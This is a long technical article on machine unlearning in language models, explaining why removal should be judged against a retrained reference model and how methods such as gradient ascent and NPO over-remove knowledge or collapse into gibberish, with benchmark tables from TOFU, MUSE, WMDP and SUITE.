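# Over-removal in machine unlearning, and why erasure must be measured in both directions

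## Removing knowledge from a trained model: aims, methods and terms

Machine unlearning is research into making a trained model lose something it has learned, such as one patient's records or the text of a novel. Most current work concerns large language models, which learn from very large bodies of text to predict the next word. Such a model stores what it learns in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can find a single record among them and delete it. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, contrast this with a database, where a single entry is easy to find and delete. The sure way to remove a document from a model is to drop it from the training data and retrain from scratch, but for a large model this costs far too much to repeat at every request. Unlearning methods instead adjust the trained model, which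 can remove too little or too much.

Both errors can occur when a developer tries to make a language model forget the Challenger disaster, the loss of a US space shuttle and its crew in January 1986. Afterwards the model should be unable to answer that the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, but still able to answer that it first flew in 1983. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses the disaster as a test topic in its benchmark, SUITE, and includes the year of the shuttle's first flight among the questions that check for damage.

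### Three aims under one name

The oldest aim is to remove the influence of particular training examples. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to make companies erase their personal data. Researchers often read this right as covering models trained on that data, though Bogen and colleagues describe that reading as still up for debate. Copyright disputes are a second motive, since authors and publishers have sued AI developers over books and articles in their training data.

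Both kinds of claimant can point to specific documents, so removal succeeds if the model is as it would have been had it never been trained on them. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) state this formally in *Position*. Call the training data D and the examples to delete F. Training involves chance, so training on D without F can produce a range of models. Removal is exact if the updated model follows the same probability distribution as a model trained on D without F. It is approximate if some chosen distance between the two distributions stays within a tolerance τ. This distance grows if the updated model keeps too much of F, and also if it responds to F in a way that no model trained without F would.

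The definition covers skills as well as text. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained, without permission, on worked mathematical solutions produced by another company's model. If its general ability in mathematics came from those solutions, a faithful deletion has to reduce that ability to the level of a model never trained on them. If the model would have had the ability anyway, unlearning should leave it intact.

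Removing facts about a topic is a different task, because the developer usually has no list of the pages that contain them. Accounts of the Challenger disaster, for example, are scattered over countless web pages. Removal succeeds if no phrasing of a question elicits the facts and the model keeps all its other knowledge. Someone therefore has to decide where the topic ends. In an example from Yoon and colleagues, a model should forget that Paris is the capital of France, which raises the question of whether it should also forget that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Evaluators who draw that boundary differently will disagree about whether a given gap in the model's knowledge is damage or success.

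The third aim is to remove a dangerous capability. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. They count unlearning as successful if accuracy on these questions falls, ideally to the 25 percent expected from guessing, while scores on general tests hold. In one of their examples, a model can no longer answer questions about synthesizing anthrax but can still help with culturing yeast. The developer wants to remove a whole field of knowledge but has only samples of it, so the removal has to extend well beyond the texts used to carry it out. This makes it harder than with a deletion request to remove only what was intended. When Li and colleagues applied their own method to Zephyr-7B, a small open model, accuracy on the biology questions fell from 63.7 to 31.2 percent,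 while the average on MMLU, a broad academic test, fell only from 58.1 to 57.1. But they concluded that the method "unlearns too much", because the model also lost introductory knowledge of virology and computer security.

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for the deletion of training data, and to call everything else done under that name suppression, editing or alignment. The field has not adopted this usage. Their paper *Position* appeared in June 2026, and a month later *LACUNA* (2026) still described the goal of unlearning as output that deviates "as much as possible" from the unwanted answer. The definition matters because a developer who compares the model with one that never saw the data has a point at which to stop, while the goal in *LACUNA* provides no such point.

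### The forget set, the retain set and the retrained model

Three terms recur in almost every experiment. The forget set holds the examples or facts that the model should lose. The retain set holds examples or facts that it should keep. Researchers use the retain set to check for damage, and often also to train the model during the removal. The retrained model is trained from the start without the forget set and is the usual standard for correct removal.

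Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built the *TOFU* benchmark, which gives a simple example of a forget set, a retain set and a retrained model. They used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and then further trained a language model on all of them. In the hardest version, the forget set covers 20 of these authors and the retain set covers the other 180. The retrained model receives the same additional training on the 180 alone. Because the authors are fictitious, it cannot have learned about the other 20 elsewhere. The additional training is short enough for a university laboratory to run.

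Retraining is impractical for the Challenger model because the disaster is mentioned throughout its pretraining data, and a version trained without those mentions would cost as much as the original. In such cases, Yoon and colleagues advise researchers to use the best available substitute, such as a smaller model retrained without the data, and to state what it does and does not approximate. Bogen and colleagues also have reservations about retraining itself, and put the phrase "gold standard" in quotation marks when they apply it to retraining. Retraining removes only the listed documents, so a model trained without a single copyrighted picture of Spiderman may still be able to draw something that looks like him.

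### How the common methods work

Training lowers a model's loss, a number that is small when the model gives high probability to a text. Gradient ascent instead changes the weights to raise the loss on the forget set. Because the loss has no upper limit, a long run can wreck the whole model. Gradient difference, or GradDiff, also raises the loss on the forget set but adds ordinary training on the retain set, which should preserve the model's other capabilities.

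Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Negative Preference Optimization*, also lowers the probability of the forget set, but measures it against the probability the original model gave. The training update for a text weakens as its probability falls below that original value.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr-7B, changes a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. It pushes the activations at one layer towards a fixed random direction for hazardous text and keeps them close to their original values for harmless text.

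Refusal training replaces the answer to each question in the forget set with a phrase such as "I do not know the answer". The model then trains on the resulting question-answer pairs in the ordinary way, usually together with the retain set.

None of these methods explicitly trains a model to match the retrained one. Gradient ascent, GradDiff and NPO push the model away from its old answer, RMU pushes its activations towards a random direction, and refusal training teaches it a stock phrase where a model that had never met the subject might well have guessed. Zhang and colleagues point out that gradient ascent may at first bring a model closer to the retrained one and then push it far past that point. How well the result matches the retrained model therefore depends largely on when the developer stops training, which in turn depends on what the developer measures.

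### Membership inference and AUC

A membership inference attack, a common measurement from privacy research, uses a model's behaviour to infer whether an example was in its training data. The simplest version uses the model's loss, which tends to be lower on text it was trained on. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the harm with a medical model. If an outsider can tell that a patient's record was in the training data, they can connect the patient with the disease, even when the model repeats nothing from the record.

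Researchers summarize such an attack by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random member of the training data above a random non-member. For example, three texts the model has never seen might have losses of 2.1, 2.4 and 2.8, while three texts from the forget set have losses of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 before removal. The forget text has the lower loss in all nine possible pairs of a forget text and an unseen one, so an attack that treats low loss as a sign of membership has an AUC of 1. After a good removal, the forget texts might have losses of 2.0, 2.5 and 2.7. The forget text then has the lower loss in five of the nine pairs, which gives an AUC of about 0.56, close to random guessing.

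If the removal continues until the losses reach 7.5, 8.0 and 9.1, the forget text has the lower loss in none of the nine pairs and the AUC is 0. This gives no protection, because an attacker who notices the pattern can reverse the rule and pick out the texts to which the model assigns unusually low probability.

Papers differ in which end of the scale they call 1. Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *LUME*, start from an attack that succeeds 100 percent of the time before removal. When GradDiff took the figure below 0.5 after the seventh pass through the data, they read it as over-unlearning. In MUSE the scale runs the other way: on a collection of news articles the original model has an AUC near 0, the retrained model 0.47, and methods that overshoot lie above 0.7. The same three situations from the example then look like this:

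| Losses of the three forget texts | AUC as Ramakrishna and colleagues orient it | AUC as Lee and colleagues orient it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 (before removal) | 1 | 0 |
| 2.0, 2.5, 2.7 (good removal) | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 7.5, 8.0, 9.1 (removal gone too far) | 0 | 1 |

An AUC of 0 thus means over-removal in one paper and under-removal in the other, so a reader needs the original model's value to interpret any other. The convention is easy to get wrong. The MUSE results for news label one method "under-unlearn", although its score is far on the over-unlearning side by the paper's own rule.

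### Under-removal and over-removal

Under-removal means leaving more of the target in the model than the retrained model has. The Challenger model shows under-removal if it refuses to discuss the disaster by name but answers "73 seconds" when a user asks about the shuttle accident of January 1986. Over-removal means pushing the model past the retrained model's behaviour on the target, or damaging what lies outside the target. The model that can no longer date Challenger's first flight has lost knowledge outside the target. A model can have both problems at once, since a method may block direct questions, miss indirect ones and damage knowledge of neighbouring facts. Peleg and colleagues found several models with both.

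Authors also use other terms, and not always for the same thing. Lee and colleagues use "over-unlearning" when the loss on the forget set has become abnormally large. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) applies the word to GradDiff models whose ordinary responses are badly distorted. Peleg and colleagues use "over-forgetting" to mean the loss of knowledge related to the target. These are separate symptoms, and a test for one can easily miss another.

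The most visible form of over-removal is degenerate output. Asked when the shuttle broke apart, the model repeats a word or produces garbled text, whereas a model that had never read about the accident would give a readable reply. Collateral forgetting is the loss of knowledge outside the target, such as knowledge of the first flight, and it can occur even when the model writes fluently.

Damage can also be invisible in conversation. The model may assign the forgotten examples a much lower probability than comparable texts it has never seen. For example, the loss may be much higher on a forgotten report on the Challenger accident than on an unseen report on some other accident, a difference that a membership inference attack can detect. The removal may also leave traces in the weights, and even in answers to questions unrelated to spaceflight, from which someone examining the model can tell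 that something was removed, and perhaps what.

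## Why the right score after removal is seldom zero

All of these failures are departures from the retrained model, and the usual formal definition of unlearning counts departures in both directions. It compares the range of models that retraining can produce with the range that unlearning can. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, used it to judge a competition that drew nearly 1,200 teams. Let R be any set of possible models, such as all those that decline to discuss the Challenger disaster. A method achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if both of these inequalities hold for every R:

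Pr[retrained model is in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[unlearned model is in R] + δ

Pr[unlearned model is in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model is in R] + δ

ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is a small allowance for rare events. When both are zero, the probabilities are equal for every R, which is exact removal.

Suppose that δ is zero and that R contains the models with a loss below 1 on a forgotten report about the accident. If 1% of retrained models but 50% of unlearned models fall in R, the second inequality requires e^ε to be at least 50, so ε is at least 3.9, which is a bad result. Now let R contain the models with a loss above 6 on the same report. If the same percentages fall in R, ε is again at least 3.9, so the definition penalizes predicting the report too poorly as much as predicting it too well.

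The first inequality covers missing behaviour. If half of the retrained models guess that the shuttle broke apart about a minute after liftoff, but only one in a hundred unlearned models does, ε is again 3.9.

Triantafillou and colleagues also interpret ε as a limit on how well an observer, given one model, can tell whether its developer retrained or unlearned it. When ε and δ are zero, the observer's two error rates add up to at least 1, which is no better than tossing a coin. If a model wrote gibberish about the shuttle, the observer would immediately recognize that it had been unlearned.

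### What a model can answer without the forget set

Zero would be the right score only if a model trained without the forget set got nothing about it right. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, explain why such a model often gets something right. They measure memorization as the probability that a model is right about an example it trained on, minus the probability that it would have been right without that training. Correct deletion removes only this difference, leaving the model as likely to be right as if it had never trained on the example.

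A classifier will label a photograph of a cat "chair" only if it trained on that photograph with that mistaken label, so after deletion it should no longer do so. If the photograph is an ordinary one with the correct label, the classifier would recognize the cat from other cats in its training data, so deletion should not change its answer. Similarly, a language model that has never read about the Challenger disaster can work out that the shuttle took off from Florida, because it has read about other launches. Yoon and colleagues add that the same fact may also appear in a document that nobody asked to delete.

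Lee and colleagues measured how much such a model gets right. Their benchmark, MUSE, tests eight unlearning methods on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. For the news test, they further trained Llama 2 7B on a forget set of 0.8 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and a retain set of 1.6 million. They trained a second copy of the original model on the retain set alone to serve as the retrained model. Because Llama 2 7B is older than the articles, this copy cannot have read the forget set.

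To test for verbatim memory, they gave each model the opening of a forgotten article and compared its continuation with the real one. The comparison uses ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, here on a scale up to 100. They scored answers to factual questions in the same way, first for the forget set and then, as a check on utility, for the retain set. MUSE also has a privacy score and two tests of how methods cope with large and repeated requests. On news, some of the results were:

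| Model | Verbatim text, forget set | Factual recall, forget set | Factual recall, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GradDiff | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 |
| NPO with retain training | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 |

The retrained model scored 20.8 for reproducing text and 33.1 for recalling facts from articles that were not in its training data. Any fluent continuation of a news story shares some names and common words with the real one, and a question often contains part of its answer. Gradient ascent reached zero on both scores because the model had stopped producing usable text on any subject, and its score for retained knowledge fell from 55.2 to 0. NPO with retain training reproduced far less text than the retrained model but recalled many more facts, so it removed too much of the text and too little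 of the knowledge.

Lee and colleagues write that an unlearned model should resemble the retrained one on any metric. But they count lower as better for these two scores, and they describe methods that fell below the retrained model as performing "exceptionally well". On the Harry Potter books, the retrained model scored 14.3 and 28.9, while four of the eight methods scored 0.0 on both.

### Scores below chance

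Like Li and colleagues, *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) treats a score of 25 percent, the expected result of guessing among four options, as successful removal. A developer who assumes that lower is better will push the score further down, and below 25 percent the model's answers begin to carry information about the correct option again.

On a question with four options, someone who knows nothing about the answer considers each option equally likely, an uncertainty of log2(4) = 2 bits. If a model never picks the right option, its pick rules one out. The remaining three leave an uncertainty of log2(3), or about 1.585 bits, so the pick reveals log2(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. On a question with two options, the pick reveals the whole answer, because the right option must be the other one.

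For a four-option question and an accuracy of a, the amount revealed is

2 − H(a) − (1 − a) × log2(3), where H(a) = −a × log2(a) − (1 − a) × log2(1 − a),

if the wrong picks fall evenly on the other three options. The result is zero at 25 percent and rises on either side. A model that is always wrong reveals as much per question as one that is right 61 percent of the time, which is close to Zephyr-7B's score on the WMDP biology questions before removal. Asking again makes matters worse. If the wrong picks vary at random from one try to the next, an outsider will have seen all three wrong options after 5.5 tries on average, and then knows the answer for certain.

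According to *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), clinical tests for feigned impairment rest on the same principle: people who cannot answer score at chance, so scoring well below it takes knowledge of the answers. A low score alone does not prove that a model has such knowledge. A model that always picks option A will score 20 percent on a test where A is right a fifth of the time, whatever it knows. A model that doesn't know the answers can also score below chance when the wrong options include a common mistake. On the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, the standard error at chance is about 1.2 percentage points, so a score of 23 percent is weak evidence of such knowledge.

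Some researchers no longer aim for the lowest possible score. *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) treats scores near 25 percent on WMDP as ideal, "rather than arbitrarily low accuracy". For image classifiers, *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) warns that accuracy on the forget set "should not be minimized blindly" and compares it with a retrained model's accuracy.

### How scores that count only residue favour over-removal

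A residual-only metric is a score that improves whenever a test finds less of the target, with no lower limit. The case against using one by itself has three premises:

1. The metric keeps improving as suppression increases.
2. The retrained model scores worse on it than the best possible value.
3. Researchers use the metric to choose between methods, settings and stopping points.

So once several candidates have passed the retrained model's level, researchers will prefer the one furthest past it.

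A metric that always counts a lower score as better will, by definition, keep improving as the score falls to zero, and such metrics are still in use. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) treats lower ROUGE-L on the forget set as better and, in its membership test, also favors higher loss on forgotten text. By that standard, the best result would be loss so high that an attacker could reverse the usual rule and treat high loss as a sign that the text was in the training data. The MUSE results support the claim that a model never trained on the text can still score above zero on text overlap and factual recall. The claim would fail for a target that a model could get right only by having seen it, such as a random password.

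The third premise concerns research practice, where Yoon and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which methods built to block answers score highest, so "better unlearning" comes to mean more reliable suppression. Researchers also use the score to decide when to stop a run, because the common methods do not aim at the retrained model. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) call this the "missing targets" problem in *Attribute-to-Delete*. They add that the right loss differs between examples, so a run can overshoot on some while undershooting on others.

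The argument that a lower score can mean worse removal applies only to models that already score below the retrained model. One method in MUSE left verbatim recall of the news articles at 57.2, almost where it started, so a lower score would have meant better removal.

### Whether a utility score solves the problem

An obvious objection is that researchers also measure what the model should keep, so a method that badly damages the model cannot rank first. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) ranks methods by a single number that combines forgetting and retention. Its forgetting score is the fraction by which unlearning lowers a judge's worst-case grade on the forget set, so it reaches 1 only when that grade is zero. The paper subtracts from this score the fraction of retain-set performance that the model has lost.

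This does catch a collapse. On the MUSE scores for verbatim news text, gradient ascent gets 1 for forgetting minus 1 for lost knowledge, which is 0. But the retrained model gets 0.644 (1 − 20.8/58.4) minus 0.004, which is 0.64, and NPO with retain training gets 0.979 minus 0.266, which is 0.71. NPO scores higher than the retrained model despite losing more than a quarter of the knowledge it was meant to keep, because its extra suppression adds more to the score than the lost knowledge subtracts. If the evaluator measures factual recall instead of verbatim text, NPO scores below zero, so the ranking depends on which trace of the target the evaluator measures.

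Utility is also a poor signal for when to stop unlearning. Lee and colleagues checked retained knowledge after each pass through the data and stopped a run once the score fell below the retrained model's 55.0. For gradient ascent, the first score below that was 0.0, so retained knowledge had collapsed entirely between two consecutive checks.

Yoon and colleagues point out that someone has to decide what counts as utility, and damage to anything else goes unmeasured. Utility tests also leave out questions about the target. A model that answers those questions in gibberish and all others well therefore gets full marks for both removal and utility, although no retrained model would behave that way.

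The competition that Triantafillou and colleagues ran left less room for this trade. They scored forgetting by closeness to retrained models, so extra suppression did not raise the score. They then multiplied that score by the model's accuracy relative to the retrained models.

### Choosing a reference when nobody can retrain

The right score after removal has to come from a reference model. Georgiev and colleagues call the choice of model "somewhat arbitrary", since any useful model will do as long as it does not depend on the forget set. Even retraining gives a range of values. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026), retraining the model again from scratch shifted the results for individual facts by as much as 0.93 nats at the 90th percentile, a factor of about 2.5 in probability. A smaller gap between an unlearned model and a single retrained one is therefore weak evidence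 that unlearning removed too much or too little.

The right score also depends on the aim of the removal. For removing a concept or capability, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) propose using as the reference a model that never trained on any example of it, including examples missing from the developer's forget set. The right score is then lower than when the aim is to delete particular documents. They concede that for some general abilities, such as detecting edges in images, there may be no natural set of examples to leave out.

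For hazardous knowledge most researchers use chance level, which costs nothing to compute. It assumes that a model ignorant of the subject can only guess. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested that assumption, although their main interest was in models that resist tampering. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data from which they had filtered text related to biological threats. The stronger filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. The weaker one let a classifier rescue some documents in the last stage of training. All three models then answered the WMDP biology questions:

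| Questions | No filter | Stronger filter | Weaker filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| 405 that other models answered from the options alone | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The remaining 868 | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| 1,076 with no options shown | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |

Chance is 25 percent throughout, yet the filtered models scored about 40 percent on the full set. Much of the gap comes from cues in how the exam questions are written. Always picking the longest option gives 46 percent, and three other models scored between 50 and 55 percent without seeing the questions. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found similar cues, including that "All of the above" is usually right. The filtered models did score at chance in the last row of the table, which comes from a different format where the researchers hid the options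 and compared the probability that the model gave to each answer separately.

Chance level is therefore a fair reference for the format without options but much too low for the full multiple-choice test. Zephyr-7B's score of 31.2 percent after RMU may already have been too low, given that the filtered models scored 40 percent. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but Zephyr was the stronger model before removal and was probably better at using such cues.

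O'Brien and colleagues also treat lower scores as better. On the multiple-choice questions, they rank their filtered models behind circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text after training. This ranking places a model that never learned the material below a model that had learned it.

Filtered models are also imperfect references, because the knowledge they end up with depends on the filter. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medical content from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For some models they removed whole documents, and for others only the medical words within them. At the largest size, unfiltered training needed about a thirtieth of the computation to match the document-filtered model's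 loss on medical text, and about a seven-thousandth to match the word-filtered model's. Rathi and Radford wanted medical ability to be "as-bad-as-possible", so they had no reason to prefer the milder filter. A good reference requires a filter that removes the target knowledge and leaves the knowledge around it intact.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured the loss on correct answers to medical questions, relative to a model trained on unfiltered data. In their largest models, of about a billion parameters, filtering documents raised the loss by 1.27 and filtering words raised it by 3.04. Applying RMU to the document-filtered model brought the total increase to 4.69. RMU overshot both references, but the size of the error is uncertain because it depends on the choice of reference. The excess was 3.42 over the document-filtered model and 1.65 over the word-filtered one.

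A filtered model can also supply the target that gradient ascent lacks. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), Zephyr-7B learns to imitate one of the *Deep Ignorance* models on prompts from the biology forget set, so the training has a definite end point. Georgiev and colleagues do something similar for image classifiers without a second model, by predicting what a retrained model would output and training the existing one to match.

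A reference that is easier to obtain is the model's own behaviour on comparable material it never learned. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) uses a measure of recognition that stays high when a model has kept information but does not reveal it in its output. In Gemma 2 9B, RMU lowered this measure from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for items the model had never learned. This check works only alongside others because, as Georgiev and colleagues observe, a classifier reduced to random output treats forgotten and unseen examples alike, so it passes any test that compares only those two.

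Finally, the developer may not want the model to behave like a retrained one. A retrained model may invent a plausible answer about a patient whose records it never saw, or give the correct one from another source, and a company may prefer a refusal. Yoon and colleagues regard this preference as a policy, which evaluators should test as written. If the policy is refusal, an overlap score near zero is the right result. But gibberish also scores near zero, so the evaluator has to check that the reply is a refusal and that the model still answers questions the policy does not cover.

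## Degenerate outputs

Gibberish is common after unlearning because most methods lower the probability of the old answer without training the model to give a specific new one. In tests by Peleg and colleagues, the original model correctly named Pad 39B as the launch pad for Challenger's last flight. After unlearning with one method, the model began its reply with "Pad 14" and counted upwards, and with another, it turned to relativity and quantum mechanics.

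### Why gradient ascent does not stop

A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a score z, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and turns these scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Let p be the probability of the target token, say the "73" in "73 seconds after liftoff". The loss is −log p. Its derivative is −(1 − p) with respect to the target's logit and p_j with respect to the logit of any other token j. Ordinary training moves each logit against its derivative, so with a step size of η it raises the target's logit by η(1 − p). This step shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1, so training slows down as the model learns the token.

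Gradient ascent lowers the target's logit by η(1 − p) at each step, where η is the learning rate and p is the target's probability. This reduction grows as p falls, from 0.1η when p is 0.9 to 0.5η when p is 0.5 and 0.99η when p is 0.01. Once p is close to zero, each further step adds at least about η to the loss, so the loss grows without bound.

The other tokens rise in proportion to their own probabilities, so the most likely alternative increases its lead. If training could move the logits independently, one token would end up with nearly all the probability. This is probably one reason collapsed models repeat a single word.

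In a real model, the logits all depend on the same weights. Zhang and colleagues analyzed a simple classifier and found that an example the model has already unlearned still changes the weights by a roughly constant amount at every step. In a language model, those weights also produce grammar and answers on every other subject, so the damage spreads. GradDiff's retain training counteracts the damage for the retain set, but its loss does not reward a readable reply to a forget question.

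### How NPO slows the collapse

NPO's loss depends on r, the probability of the whole answer divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The loss is the average over the forget set of

(2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. The resulting update is the gradient ascent update multiplied by a weight:

w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

The weight starts at 1, and β determines how fast it falls:

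| r | w at β = 0.05 | w at β = 0.1 | w at β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| 0.000001 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.008 |

Halving the probability of each token in a 20-token answer is enough to reach a ratio of one in a million. At β = 0.1, NPO still applies 40 percent of its initial weight at that ratio. Tang and Khanna (2026) use similar values in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, setting β to 0.4 for NPO on the TOFU benchmark and to 0.05 on MUSE. As β approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent.

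Zhang and colleagues also proved how fast the two methods move a logistic regression's weights away from their original values, provided that the forget examples are nearly at right angles to one another. The distance grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent but only with its logarithm under NPO, so in a long NPO run, taking a hundred times as many steps adds only a fixed distance. The proof assumes plain gradient descent, whereas their language-model experiments used AdamW, an optimizer that rescales the updates, so the theorem explains those results only roughly.

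The experiments used TOFU's invented authors and a chat version of Llama 2 7B. Forget quality was the p-value from a statistical test comparing the unlearned model with the retrained one. The p-value is high when the test finds no difference between the two models, and any value above 0.05 counted as meaningful forgetting.

With 1 percent of the authors in the forget set, forget quality under gradient ascent peaked at the sixth training step and then declined sharply. With 5 or 10 percent, it rose to a peak below 0.05 and then fell to a tiny fraction of that. Utility meanwhile dropped to zero and the answers became gibberish. A residual-only metric would have missed the decline in forget quality. Stopping at the peak would limit the damage, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in when it occurred.

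NPO levelled off instead of collapsing. Adding retain training raised its utility and, up to a point, its forget quality. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain examples preserve the usual form of an answer while NPO removes the facts. The model then writes a fluent sentence with the wrong details, much as a retrained model would. With enough weight on retain training, forget quality stayed above 0.05 even when the forget set covered 90 percent of the authors.

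Unlearning that degrades a model more slowly can still end in complete collapse. Peleg and colleagues used NPO to remove the Challenger disaster from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. When they quadrupled the learning rate, the share of facts they could still extract fell from 44 to 4 percent, but the model's replies to ordinary requests were ruined. An AI judge compared those replies with the original model's on a scale where 50 means equally good, and the score fell from 44.9 to 9.4. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell only from 56.2 to 54.0 percent, since a model can pick an option without writing a sentence.

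### Gibberish in recent tests

Peleg and colleagues measured how often several methods produce gibberish on forget questions. They trained with every method on the forget and retain sets of their benchmark, SUITE. In the main experiment, they removed four topics one after another: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship. They then asked the final model about all four.

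Besides GradDiff and NPO, they tested PDU, which treats forgetting and retention as a constrained optimization problem, and JensUn, which trains the model to reply "No idea". JensUn++ is their own revision of JensUn. The table gives the percentage of replies that were gibberish:

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B, Challenger | Llama-3.2-3B, all topics | Ministral-3-3B, all topics | Qwen3.5-9B, all topics |
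|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| GradDiff | 98.2 | 84.1 | 94.1 | 30.2 |
| PDU | 85.2 | 79.6 | 58.0 | 91.8 |
| JensUn | 83.8 | 77.2 | 73.2 | 91.9 |
| NPO | 23.0 | 25.3 | 12.8 | 30.2 |
| JensUn++ | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

An AI judge classified the replies, and 14 people checked a sample. They disagreed on only 4 of 278 replies. They were told to call a reply gibberish only if they could not follow it as language, so a fluent but false reply counted as readable.

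Gibberish rates depend heavily on the model and the procedure. When Peleg and colleagues used GradDiff to remove four topics from Llama one after another, 84.1 percent of its replies were gibberish, compared with 32.0 percent when they removed all four at once. They chose each method's settings by how well it forgot, what it retained and how well it handled ordinary requests. They did not select for less gibberish on forget questions, so other settings might have produced less of it.

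A model that produces mostly gibberish about a topic may still retain knowledge of it. After GradDiff, 82.5 percent of Llama's replies about the Salem witch trials were gibberish, yet the model still gave 76 percent of the facts in response to at least one phrasing of a question. A general test can also miss the problem. The same model scored 57.2 percent on MMLU, compared with 58.0 percent before unlearning.

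### When the objective or the score favours gibberish

NPO's loss has a lower limit, but the model approaches it only as the probability of the old answer approaches zero. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, object that such an objective still favours unlikely text, which may be gibberish. They illustrate this with a TOFU question about which book by an invented author shows the influence of his father's work as a radiologist. They scored three replies by their log-likelihood under the original model, where a lower number means less likely text:

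| Source of the reply | Reply | Log-likelihood | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | the correct title | −0.0074 | 0.9998 |
| Retrained model | an invented title, "The X-Ray of Shadows" | −0.9984 | 0.0061 |
| Collapsed model | "keen keen keen", and so on | −1.5005 | 0.2824 |

Correct removal produces a wrong but readable title, like the retrained model's, but by log-likelihood the gibberish looks like the best removal. This comparison is only an illustration, because gradient ascent lowers the probability of the correct answer and does not score the model's own replies in this way.

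The attribution score in the last column comes from their alternative, DareU. DareU first trains a classifier to guess whose data a reply draws on. The model then answers forget questions, and reinforcement learning rewards it when the classifier does not attribute the reply to the person whose data the model should forget. A second term keeps the model's behaviour on the retain set close to the original. The best attribution score is zero for every example, so training has a definite end point.

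Lu and colleagues report that DareU produces less gibberish than gradient ascent does, but its objective still leaves some room for gibberish. A model that replaces the correct title with "keen keen keen" lowers its score from 0.9998 to 0.2824, which earns a reward, though a smaller one than a readable guess would earn. A false reply that resembles another person's data can also score close to zero.

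An evaluator's score can create the same incentive as a training objective. Tang and Khanna add a term to existing methods that pushes the activations for forget examples away from those for retain examples. They tested it with SimNPO, a variant of NPO that does without the comparison with the original model, on Llama-3.2-3B and all 400 questions in a TOFU forget set. A separate classifier estimated the probability that each reply was clean text:

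| Strength of the added term | Overall unlearning score | Probability of clean text | Share of the most frequent four-token sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (SimNPO alone) | 0.688 | 0.868 | 0.056 |
| 0.3 | 0.766 | 0.887 | 0.076 |
| 0.5 | 0.781 | 0.781 | 0.228 |
| 1 (default) | 0.785 | 0.585 | 0.474 |
| 2 | 0.780 | 0.481 | 0.618 |

As the strength increases from 0.3 to 1, the unlearning score rises by only 0.019, while the probability of clean text falls by 0.302. At the default strength, a single four-token sequence makes up almost half of the output. The model doesn't refuse at any setting. Tang and Khanna acknowledge that their score is "blind to output usability", because degenerate text avoids the forgotten answer just as well as a sensible reply.

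They argue that the gains at the default strength are still real because the model also becomes harder to retrain on the forgotten material. But the model resists retraining even better at the milder strength of 0.3, so this evidence favours 0.3. The default strength has an advantage when deletion requests keep coming. Over four successive requests on news articles, the model's score for retained knowledge fell by 3 percent at the default strength and by 87 percent at 0.3.

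### False statements about real people

Suppression can also replace a true answer with a fluent but false one. The probabilities of all possible tokens add up to 1, so making the true answer less likely makes other text more likely. Gradient ascent shifts probability to alternatives that were already likely, which for a question about a scandal may well be other scandals.

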